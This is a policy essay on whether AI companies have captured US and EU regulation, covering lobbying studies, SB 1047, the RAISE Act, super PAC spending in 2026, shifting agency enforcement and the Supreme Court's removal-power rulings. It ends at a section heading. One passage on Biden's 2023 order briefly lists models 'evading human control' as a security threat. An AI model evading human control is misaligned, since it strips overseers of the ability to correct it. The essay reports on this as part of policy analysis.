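Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. They worried mainly that industry would secure weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using policy against competitors. Fifteen pointed to agenda-setting (influencing which problems and remedies officials consider), and 13 pointed to direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners.

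None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI, and only two were current or former government staff. The interviewer also showed each of them a list of ways industry might exert influence, which probably made some answers more likely. The study is a useful early account, but it is now old. Only four experts considered donations important at the time, and one of them mentioned a venture capital firm's announcement that it would start funding candidates.

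The interviewees also proposed 14 goals for AI regulation. Almost all wanted to prevent harm, but they differed over aims such as innovation, competitiveness and giving communities more power. It is hard to prove that a policy has departed from the public interest if experts can't agree on what the public interest requires.

Yew and Judge describe in more detail how agenda-setting could work. In their account, developers present their safety tests as rigorous enough for the public to rely on, but also say that the science of testing is too young for binding rules. Both claims favour leaving developers in charge. Government institutes and academics then work on improving the tests, sometimes with industry money, and their involvement makes the voluntary system look more respectable. SB 53 partly fits this account because it lets developers write their own safety frameworks, but it also requires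 them to follow those frameworks.

Yew and Judge also describe technologies that help companies avoid existing law. A messaging company that encrypts messages so it can't read them protects its users' privacy, but also spares itself the expense of handing messages over to investigators. Yew and Judge sensibly accept that such technologies may work as advertised, so they show how a safety technique could serve a company's interests, but not that companies adopted it for that reason or that any law would have been stricter without it.

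The most alarming study is *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026). They compiled a list of 27 mechanisms of capture from earlier research and media reports, then looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, about the final negotiations over the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances, most often attempts to influence public debate. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. They urge policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency.

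The count can't support that conclusion, and Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs. An executive who tells a journalist that regulation stifles innovation is trying to influence policy, but the article may not show whether any official was persuaded. The other common category, "elusion of law", covers violations and disputed readings of copyright, privacy, antitrust and labour law. A company that breaks copyright law may be defying regulators rather than controlling them. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a comment on the findings acknowledges that they don't establish a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power.

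News articles miss any meeting that nobody leaks to a reporter. Interviews can uncover some of these meetings, but they rely on the memories of people willing to talk, who usually weren't there. Neither method can show what officials would have done if the companies had stayed silent. To find that out, a researcher would need successive drafts of a law, dated letters asking for changes, and some record of why officials agreed to them.

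Tran and colleagues did use official records. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests about AI and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, duplicates and other unsuitable files. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Just 38 organisations, some from industry and some not, produced 55% of the citations to commenters' own work. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the idea that industry overwhelms regulators with information.

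This is good evidence against one route to capture, but companies may not need that route. An executive who can explain a concern to an official in person has less reason to send a heavily footnoted letter. The study also doesn't measure whether the comments changed anyone's mind, since many of the requests have not yet led to regulation.

### What did the industry ask for, and what did it get?

Four decisions give a better test, because in each case one can compare what companies wanted with the result.

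| Decision | What much of the industry wanted | What it got | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, September 2024 | A veto | A veto, after amendments had already softened the bill | Strong signs of influence, capture unproven |
| US Senate vote on US state AI laws, July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium | A 99–1 defeat | Not capture |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | A veto or a weaker law | Lower fines and no ban on releasing dangerous models | Closest to weak capture, but unproven |
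| EU Omnibus, July 2026 | A two-year pause, including for general-purpose models | A delay of 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems only | Influence likely, capture unproven |

#### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its author, Scott Wiener, weakened it in August 2024 after Anthropic and others objected. Among other changes, he dropped a proposed new agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a model had caused harm. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta continued to oppose it. The legislature passed it by a large majority, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

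Newsom objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, when a small model used in a risky setting could be just as dangerous. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain very well why he signed SB 53 a year later, since that law also selects models by the computing power used to train them. SB 53 is more popular with developers mainly because it doesn't require outside audits and demands much less of them before they release a model.

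However, Nancy Pelosi, several other Democrats in Congress and some academics also opposed the bill, though at least one of the academics had a start-up with venture capital backing. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report favoured transparency rules like those in SB 53. He may simply have preferred a lighter law. The companies clearly tried to change the outcome and plausibly succeeded, but nobody has produced records showing that they were decisive, rather than his political allies or his own opinions.

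#### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped US states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In March OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from those laws, and other large technology companies and investors supported a moratorium. Anthropic opposed it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

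The defeat shows that the industry doesn't control Congress, though the margin makes opposition to the moratorium look stronger than it was. Senators had been negotiating a shorter version until the deal collapsed, and Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* described supporters' attempt that November to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill. Senator Brian Schatz promised that Democrats would block it.

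Congress left the measure out of the defence bill, but in December Trump signed an executive order against US state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state's law by order, though he can tell the Justice Department to challenge it in court and threaten to withhold federal money. Birhane and colleagues therefore overstate the order when they describe it as a ban on such laws. The companies that wanted a moratorium lost in the Senate but then got some of what they wanted from the president. This doesn't prove that he was captured either, since he had campaigned on lighter regulation of AI.

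#### The rewriting of the RAISE Act

New York provides the clearest comparison because its legislature had already approved a stricter text. The bill that passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology trade groups and investors lobbied against it. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

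The loss of the ban matters much more than the lower fines that attracted attention. The ban would have let New York object to a dangerous model before anybody was hurt, and even the old fines were small compared with a leading developer's revenue.

The case meets much of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. A bill that both houses passed is decent evidence of a public purpose, and the final law is clearly nearer to what industry wanted. It is less clear that industry caused the change. Hochul said she wanted New York to match California, which is a respectable aim, and Trump had threatened US states with lawsuits about a week before she signed. She also didn't give companies everything they wanted, since New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained a new AI office in its financial regulator.

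The case for capture would be much stronger if letters or drafts showed that Hochul's office adopted the industry's wording for the industry's reasons. Even then it would be weak capture, because New Yorkers are better off with the final law than with no law. The changes also contradict Sacks's theory, since they exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

#### The EU Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the main duties in the AI Act for two years. The Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify digital regulation. As National Law Review reported, the final version took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Duties for systems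 built into regulated products were delayed by a year, to August 2028.

Birhane and colleagues cite the Commission's adoption of the call to "simplify" the Act as a sign of industry's influence. The change of position in four months is suspicious, but the Commission had another reason for it. European standards bodies were late in finishing the technical standards that companies were supposed to use to comply. Without them, many companies would have had to guess what the law required. The European Parliament and national governments also approved the delay.

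The industry didn't get everything it wanted. The duties on general-purpose models started on time and became enforceable in August 2026, within days of the Omnibus, which also added a ban on "nudification" systems. Frontier developers gained surprisingly little if they were the ones who captured the process.

Companies may have had more success with the code of practice, which industry helped to draft. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis by Cabrera and others, which found that the code became weaker at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. Changes between drafts are good evidence that a policy moved, but proving capture would also require linking them to companies' requests and ruling out other reasons, such as doubt about whether the Act allowed the stronger provisions.

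### Did AI money buy the 2026 elections?

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the midterms. Super PACs are political committees that can spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation that overrides US state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The other network, Public First, wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because the gift can free other money for campaigning.

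Reports of how much the networks spent differ because they count different things.

| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only, from federal records |
| Stan | $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
| NDTV Profit | More than $117 million | Public First's own figure of $63 million, plus at least $54 million from Leading the Future |

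*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) attributes the $79 million total to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. It is probably the best figure for spending on congressional races. The two amounts in NDTV Profit add up to much more, partly because they seem to include other races, such as the Florida governor's race, on which Leading the Future spent over $2 million. Public First's own count may also include costs that it doesn't have to report as spending on a particular federal candidate. Either way, the networks spent far less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the elections.

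The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The total is roughly $23 million, slightly more than the $21.3 million that Sledge found in federal records. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

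The victory also had drawbacks. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races, and he attributes this caution to public anger about data centres and jobs.

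In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of Public First's 17 won, including Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it was more persuasive. The candidate it spent the most on in a competitive race, Republican Darline Graham, lost a Senate contest in South Carolina. Stan puts the spending on her behalf at $4.8 million, while NDTV Profit gives more than $4.1 million.

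Even winning candidates didn't always do as their backers hoped. Byron Donalds, the Florida candidate whom Leading the Future backed, supported US state AI regulation that the group's donors opposed. This fits older research on Congress, which rarely found that contributions changed legislators' votes. It's too early to tell how the new members will vote, but so far donors seem to have spent a lot of money for little influence. People with stakes in AI companies also paid for much of the campaigning on both sides, so this wasn't simply a contest between industry and the public.

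The money could still influence legislators it was never spent against. A politician who watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor a bill, and that decision wouldn't appear in any voting record. According to NDTV Profit, the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said in a statement that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. If so, the network doesn't need a majority, because 41 reluctant senators would be enough to stop a bill.

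## How much do agencies change when another party takes power?

The donors who fought over AI in the 2026 elections assumed that it matters who governs. Researchers have measured how much it matters in older fields of regulation. Within months, a new president can change how many companies an agency sues. Presidents have had much less effect on the career officials who do most of an agency's work, and on serious criminal cases that take years to prepare. But nearly all of this evidence dates from before 2025, and the president's control over agencies has grown considerably since then.

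### Reagan and the clean-air inspectors

Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 determined to reduce environmental regulation. In 1988 the political scientist B. Dan Wood published a study of what happened next at the EPA. He took monthly figures from 1977 to 1985 for monitoring air pollution and acting against polluters, and looked for changes after each of the main political events. This description of his method comes from Wikisum's *Principals, bureaucrats, and responsiveness in Clean Air enforcements*, a summary in an archive of graduate students' notes that comes with no guarantee of accuracy.

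Reagan began by appointing opponents of regulation to almost every post he could fill at the Environmental Protection Agency, including its head and the official in charge of clean air. But enforcement jumped around the time of his inauguration, apparently because career officials wanted to finish as much as possible before the new leadership stopped them, and it stayed high for several months. It fell only when deep budget cuts took effect in October 1981. After the agency's head, Anne Gorsuch, resigned in March 1983 during a series of congressional investigations, enforcement returned at once to its 1980 level and kept rising.

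The budget cuts may have worked simply because the agency had less money. But Congress had approved them, so career officials may also have concluded that resistance was pointless once Congress and the president agreed. The two explanations are hard to separate because the cuts reduced the agency's funding and showed that agreement at the same time.

When Wood combined his monthly figures into yearly ones, the EPA appeared to have obeyed Reagan, because the months of resistance were no longer visible in the annual totals. Yearly figures can therefore make an agency look more obedient than it was.

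*The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Wood and Waterman, 1991) extended the work to seven agencies under Jimmy Carter and Reagan. All seven changed what they did in response to political pressure. Appointments had more effect than budgets, legislation, signals from Congress or reorganisations. Leadership mattered in the clean-air study too. New appointees achieved little there until the money ran out, which seems to conflict with this finding, but the EPA's recovery began when its head left. The seven agencies included independent commissions such as the FTC, whose members the president couldn't then dismiss at will. Presidents could evidently still steer those commissions by filling vacancies and choosing who led them.

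### Appointees leave and career officials stay

In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched personnel records for almost two million US federal employees with voter registrations from 1997 to 2019, a period with three changes of president. Political appointees were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one, and 46 points more likely to be Republicans under a Republican. The researchers found virtually no such cycle among career officials, and no evidence that belonging to the president's party helped them win promotion.

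Political appointees held only about 0.24% of federal positions, so a change of party replaced the leadership and left almost everyone else in place. Agencies therefore keep staff who know their past work, but many officials work for leaders they disagree with.

Spenkuch and colleagues measured the cost of this disagreement by following more than 15,000 procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government and monitor the contracts. They compared each officer's contracts in years when her own party held the presidency with those in years when it didn't. When it didn't, cost overruns were higher by about 1% of a contract's original value, or about $100,000 on a $10 million contract. This made the average overrun about 6% larger.

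The effect appeared mainly in large, complicated contracts, where an officer's effort matters most, and around both the Bush–Obama and the Obama–Trump transitions. Officers didn't seem to receive harder work under a president they opposed. Surveys suggest that morale was the cause, because federal employees reported more effort and a stronger attachment to their agency's mission when their party held the White House. The effect is real but small, and few people would want to replace the whole civil service every four years to avoid it. But an inspector who thinks her agency has abandoned its purpose might lose far more motivation than a procurement officer who buys office repairs.

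Departures of senior career officials rise in a president's first year, especially from agencies whose staff disagree with him, according to research cited by Spenkuch and colleagues. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2015) offers a theory of which officials leave. It assumes that some officials care about policy and others only about their pay, and that an official who resigns feels less responsible for a policy she dislikes.

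A simple version of their model puts current policy at 0 on a scale. A left-wing president wants −10 and a right-wing president wants +10. Of two right-leaning officials, a moderate wants +4 and an enthusiast wants +12. Each judges a new policy by how much closer it is to her ideal than current policy is. If the left-wing president imposes −10, both officials lose 10 points. If the right-wing president later imposes +10, the enthusiast gains 10, because policy moves from 12 points away from her ideal to 2. The moderate loses 2, because policy moves from 4 points away to 6. The enthusiast therefore has a good reason to wait for the next election, and the moderate has little reason to.

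Cameron and colleagues conclude that repeated swings between presidents with extreme views would gradually leave an agency staffed by committed partisans on both sides and people who don't care about policy. They did not test this on data. Spenkuch and colleagues found a steady party balance, but that doesn't rule this out, since the balance would also hold if moderates of both parties left at similar rates.

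### Serious crimes and close elections

Party does not matter equally to everything an agency does. Ozymy, Menard and Jarrell (2021), in *Persistence or Partisanship*, analysed 2,588 EPA criminal prosecutions from 1983 to 2019, or about 70 a year, and found no consistent pattern of harsher outcomes under Democrats or much lighter ones under Republicans. The agency's growing experience, shrinking budget and commitment to deterring serious environmental crime explained the outcomes better.

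Criminal cases are an unusual part of the EPA's work because prosecutors reserve them for serious offences, which few politicians want to be seen excusing. Investigations also often begin under one president and end under another, which makes any difference between the two harder to detect. The result is reassuring about the worst polluters, but we can infer little from it about the routine violations that make up most of an inspector's work.

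The governing party does seem to affect routine enforcement in the US states, which carry out much of federal environmental law. Bergquist (2019), in *Controlling the Regulators*, studied how states enforced the Clean Air Act between 2000 and 2017. Because states that elect Republicans differ from states that elect Democrats in many other ways, including how much heavy industry they have, Bergquist used a regression discontinuity design to compare states where one party barely won with states where it barely lost. These states should be alike on average, apart from who took office, so a difference in enforcement between them is probably due to the winner's party.

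She concluded that governors and legislatures both influence enforcement, governors mostly through staff and legislatures mostly through budgets and procedures. Because the method relies on close elections, its results may not apply to US states that one party dominates.

North Carolina illustrates both channels. Between 2011 and 2014, under a Republican legislature and governor, budget cuts reduced the state environmental agency's staff by two-thirds. The governor raised the number of employees without civil service protection from 24 to 179. The agency's director told staff to send warning letters instead of more serious notices of violation. In February 2014 the power company Duke Energy spilled 39,000 tons of coal ash into a river, a few months after the agency had agreed to a small fine without requiring the company to remove ash from its leaking ponds. Many people argue that stricter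 terms could have prevented the spill, though that can't be proved from a single case.

### What moves quickly?

The studies conflict less than they first appear to, because they measured activities that change at different speeds.

| Activity | How soon a new president can change it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New lawsuits and fines | Within months | Appointees choose which cases to bring |
| Inspections | Months to a year or more | Career officials may carry on until orders or budget cuts stop them |
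| Rules | Usually one to several years | The agency must publish a draft, consider comments and defend the result in court |
| Serious criminal prosecutions | Several years, if at all | Investigations are long and both parties tend to support them |
| Statutes | Rarely | Congress has to pass a new law |

For an administration that dislikes a statute, the easiest and least noticed option is to leave it in place and stop suing people under it. Repealing a law requires a public vote, and withdrawing a rule requires published reasons, but an agency head who never files a case usually doesn't have to explain why.

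### Enforcement since January 2025

In the year after Trump's second inauguration, the Justice Department filed 16 civil lawsuits against polluters in cases referred by the EPA, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026). The project campaigns for stricter enforcement, but it counted the suits from federal court records that others can check. Reilly (2026), in *Watchdog*, reports 67 such suits in Joe Biden's first year and 86 in Trump's first year in office, 2017. The project also reports an 87% drop from the first year of Barack Obama's second term, which implies about 120 suits that year.

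Trump's first administration began with more lawsuits than Biden's did, so the party in power can't explain these figures by itself. This is probably partly because complex pollution cases take a long time to prepare. Work on many of the suits filed in 2017 must have begun under Obama, and work on many of those filed in 2021 under Trump. But Biden's officials presumably left cases in preparation too, which makes the figure for 2025 more remarkable. Either the new appointees chose not to file those cases or the agency no longer had the people to finish them.

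The EPA (2026) describes the same period very differently. It reports concluding 2,127 civil enforcement cases in the 2025 fiscal year, the most in nine years, and says this shows that strong enforcement is compatible with strong economic growth. Inside Climate News' *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* examined the agency's data and judged the number correct but very misleading.

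One problem with the total is that the fiscal year began on October 1, 2024, so about 30% of it had passed before Trump could affect the agency, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* points out. Another is that it counts cases concluded rather than cases started. An administration can finish many of its predecessor's cases while opening few of its own, and the total will stay high until the old cases run out. The total also combines small administrative settlements with lawsuits. Earthjustice's *Zeldin Wants You to Think His EPA Is Serious About Environmental Enforcement* found that the number of court cases concluded was the lowest in the agency's data, even as the overall total rose. Earthjustice sues the government over environmental policy and isn't neutral, but its claim fits the court records.

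The administration may also have different priorities. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden* reports that the EPA kept more than 1.6 million pounds of illegal pesticides out of the country in the 2025 fiscal year. This is useful work that US states would struggle to do themselves, but it doesn't replace lawsuits against domestic polluters. In July 2025 the agency also announced that it was cutting its staff by 23%, from 16,155 in January to 12,448. The effects of cuts this large will probably outlast the policy behind them, because a future president can order more inspections much sooner than the agency can train new inspectors.

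Financial regulators changed course as well. Cornerstone Research and New York University counted 56 new SEC cases against public companies and their subsidiaries in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 80 the year before. Because the 2025 fiscal year began under Biden, the drop after Trump took office was probably steeper.

The sharpest reversal came at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders. In February 2025 its new leadership told staff to stop most of their work, and the bureau soon dropped a lawsuit against the bank Capital One. In April it tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of its about 1,700 employees, but a federal judge stopped it. Congress had meant the bureau's director to be independent, but in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that a president could dismiss the director at will, which made the bureau an early example of a regulator whose head every new president can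 replace immediately. On his first day in office, Biden used this power to get Trump's director to resign, and Trump dismissed Biden's director soon after returning.

### The end of Humphrey's Executor

Congress designed the FTC to avoid such changes. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The 1914 statute let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

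Franklin Roosevelt tested that limit in 1933 by dismissing a conservative commissioner, William Humphrey, over political differences. Humphrey sued for his job and died before the case ended, so his executor continued it. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that Roosevelt had acted illegally. The Court held that Congress could protect the commissioners from such dismissals because their work was partly legislative and partly judicial and involved no executive power. Congress relied on this decision to create dozens of other independent agencies.

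In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited no misconduct and told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won in the lower courts, but on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice Roberts started from the first words of Article II of the Constitution, which give "the executive Power" to one president. The president must also make sure that officials carry out the laws faithfully, but he can't do all the work himself. Roberts reasoned that the president can answer for what his subordinates do only if he can dismiss them, and that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789, when it debated who could remove the heads of the first departments. Under about 80 statutes, the FTC writes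 binding rules, decides cases in its own proceedings and sues companies. Roberts considered all of these executive tasks, so he concluded that the president must be free to dismiss the FTC's members.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution doesn't mention a general power of removal, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built agencies on the understanding that it could be limited. She was especially worried about weakening the agencies' other safeguards, such as rules that reserve seats for both parties, which achieve little if a president can dismiss everyone from the other party. The FTC already had only two commissioners left, both Republicans. She warned that without limits on removal, a president could use such agencies to punish enemies and do favours for allies.

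Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared some of this concern. Congress had given independent agencies wide powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought no president would control them. The ruling gives presidents that control. Gorsuch wants the courts to return many of those powers to Congress and the judiciary. That would give a president fewer powers to abuse, but regulators could also do less under a president who wanted to enforce the law.

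### Why is the Federal Reserve different?

On the same day, the Court protected one institution, the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Court ruled five to four that she could keep her post while she challenged her removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

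Federal Reserve governors serve 14-year terms, and the law lets a president remove them only "for cause". The Supreme Court majority held that courts can review the president's stated cause, that it must be fairly serious, and that he must first give the governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, which Trump hadn't done. The Court left it to the lower courts to decide whether the allegation against the governor was true and whether it justified removing her.

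Roberts relied on history to answer the harder question of why Congress may protect a governor of the Federal Reserve from removal but not a member of the FTC. The first Congress created a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders, and a similar second bank followed. He concluded that the founders had wanted to keep monetary policy free of political interference, and that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition.

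The distinction is convenient because even a suspicion that politicians control interest rates could unsettle financial markets, but it is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in *Slaughter*. The Federal Reserve also regulates banks, and it is unclear why writing rules for banks should need less presidential control than writing rules for advertisers. Justice Barrett, who had voted against Slaughter, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. Only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined both majorities.

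The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for a similar founding-era precedent before it exempts anyone else. A safety regulator for AI, or for almost any other modern technology, would struggle to find one.

### How safe are career officials?

*Slaughter* concerned the people at the top of an agency. The Congressional Research Service notes that the case left open how far the president's power extends to lower-ranking officers and possibly to ordinary career officials. Sotomayor observed that junior officials also exercise some executive power, so an argument that the president must control everyone who exercises it has no obvious limit. At the hearing, the government's lawyer didn't deny that this argument covered lower-ranking officers and perhaps career officials.

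The executive branch has already weakened career officials' protection in another way. In October 2020 Trump ordered a new job category, Schedule F, for career officials with influence over policy, who would lose most of their rights to contest dismissal. Biden revoked the order two days after taking office. Trump revived the plan on his first day back in office, under the name Schedule Policy/Career, and the government's personnel office issued the final rule in February 2026. The office had estimated that the rule would affect about 50,000 positions, or around 2% of the federal workforce. That is roughly eight times the share of positions held by appointees in Spenkuch and colleagues' data.

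The administration argues that officials who shape policy should carry out the programme voters chose, and that managers find it too hard to remove those who obstruct it. It says hiring will still depend on merit and that it won't use the category to impose loyalty tests. But an official who can't appeal may well be more cautious about telling an appointee that a company is breaking the law, even if nobody threatens her. Other federal employees can still appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but Trump has also removed one of its members, and Sotomayor lists it among the agencies likely to lose their independence.

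### Would the old studies find the same results today?

Past swings are probably not a reliable guide to future ones. Wood and Waterman studied independent commissions whose members had some legal protection. Spenkuch and colleagues found a stable civil service under rules that made it difficult to dismiss career officials. Their data end in 2019, as do the data in the study of criminal prosecutions. If these protections helped to limit past swings, researchers who measured agencies while they were in force would underestimate what a president can do without them.

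Bergquist points out that Democratic and Republican leaders now disagree more about regulation than they did in the early and middle 20th century, and that state parties increasingly take the same positions as their national leaders. In the 1980s, Congress restrained Reagan in ways that are less likely when legislators are loyal to a president of their own party. It investigated his EPA until the agency's head resigned, and it used conditions in spending bills to resist his attempts to weaken clean-air policy.

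*Slaughter* may not change everything. Wood and Waterman showed that presidents could already steer independent agencies, and the ruling mostly lets them do it sooner. Some of the agencies' independence also rested on custom. Gorsuch notes that the SEC's statute never formally protected its commissioners from removal, yet everyone had treated them as though it did. The figures since January 2025 come from one unusually determined administration, and the next president may use these powers less, or just as forcefully in the opposite direction. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects that companies may see more regular policy shifts as presidents appoint agency heads who share their priorities.

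### The case for letting voters change regulation

Some swings are legitimate. People who vote for a president who promises lighter regulation are entitled to expect it. If unelected officials could keep the old policy for another seven years, elections would matter much less. Roberts makes this argument in *Slaughter*, writing that the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire" when one president is responsible for the whole executive branch and it performs badly.

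He adds that independent agencies were never free of politics. An agency that doesn't have to fear the president still needs money from Congress, so it may listen to a few powerful legislators whom most Americans could not vote for.

Humphrey, a former Republican congressman, joined the FTC in 1925. According to a history that Gorsuch cites, he had close ties to lumber companies in the north-west that had recently suffered from the publicity of an FTC investigation. After Roosevelt was elected by a large margin, Humphrey could still obstruct part of his programme. Independence makes a commissioner who sympathises with the industry he regulates as hard to remove as one who resists it, so it helps against capture only if the commissioners are willing to resist the industry.

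The accountability argument is strongest when a president changes policy openly. A proposal to withdraw a rule gives everyone a chance to object, and the agency must defend it in court. The argument is much weaker when an administration keeps a rule but quietly stops enforcing it. Elected legislators passed the underlying statute, and an earlier president usually signed it, so the choice of the voters who elected them counts too. An administration that wants to abandon a statute altogether should ask Congress to repeal it.

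Voters also have to see what an agency is doing before they can blame anyone for it. For the same year, the EPA announced its highest number of concluded cases in nine years and a watchdog announced a historic low in lawsuits. To make sense of both claims, a voter would need to know the difference between a fiscal year and a year of a presidential term, and between a case filed and a case concluded, and most voters won't look into this.

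### A duty that only one party enforces

Assume that a safety duty costs a company $10 million a year to follow. One party enforces it and the other doesn't. While the enforcing party is in power, a company that ignores the duty has a 30% chance of a $50 million fine for each year of violation. Its expected cost is

0.30 × $50 million = $15 million,

so it is cheaper to comply.

Then the other party wins. No one will fine the company this year, but federal law generally gives agencies five years to seek civil penalties, so a later administration could still do so. Suppose the enforcing party has an even chance of winning the next election and would be just as likely to punish old violations as new ones. The expected cost of ignoring the duty becomes

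0.50 × 0.30 × $50 million = $7.5 million.

The company now saves $2.5 million a year by ignoring the law. To make compliance worthwhile again, the fine would have to exceed $66.7 million, twice the $33.3 million that would be enough if both parties enforced the law. Even this estimate is optimistic, because evidence gets harder to find over time and a new administration with a depleted staff may prefer to pursue current violations.

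A company may not comply with a duty even before power changes hands if it expects the next party not to enforce it. Suppose complying requires an $80 million safety system that lasts eight years, an average of $10 million a year, and that a company without the system expects $15 million in fines for each year the duty is enforced. If both parties enforced the duty, the company would expect 8 × $15 million = $120 million in fines without the system, so it would build it. If it expects only four years of enforcement and no later penalties for old violations, its expected fines are 4 × $15 million = $60 million. It would then expect to pay less in fines than the system would cost, even if the party in power enforces the law as strictly as it can.

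## What has happened to US oversight of AI since 2025?

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the companies building the most powerful AI models to report on those models to the federal government. President Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. But federal oversight continued. By May 2026 Trump's officials had signed testing agreements with more companies than Biden's had, and by October they were considering whether to make developers report again.

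### Biden's order and its repeal

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start demanding information about "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

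Until Commerce wrote a better test, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government what training runs they had planned or begun, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights from theft, and what they had found when they tried to make the model misbehave. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

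The order only required developers to report information, so a developer whose tests went badly had to disclose the results but didn't need permission to release the model. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finished the rule when Biden left office. Withdrawing a finished rule would probably have taken Trump's officials a year or more. Because the reporting requirement rested on an executive order instead, Trump could end it by signing another.

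Three days after the repeal, Trump signed an order (Federal Register, 2025) directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. It also directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of "global AI dominance". Because the order called for a review of individual measures rather than cancelling them all, lawyers were unsure at first how much would go. National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* said that the full effect was still being assessed, but a surprising amount survived.

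| Part of Biden's system | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Compulsory reports from developers and owners of computing clusters | Ended in January 2025 |
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | California adopted the same figure in SB 53 |
| Rules for agencies' own use and purchase of AI | Trump ordered his budget office to revise them |
| AI Safety Institute | Still exists, after two changes of name |
| Agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Trump's officials added Google, Microsoft and xAI |
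| Consortium of companies and universities working on AI safety measurement | Still exists, under a new name |

The only item in the table that ended outright was also the only one that compelled developers to do anything.

### A testing body with three names

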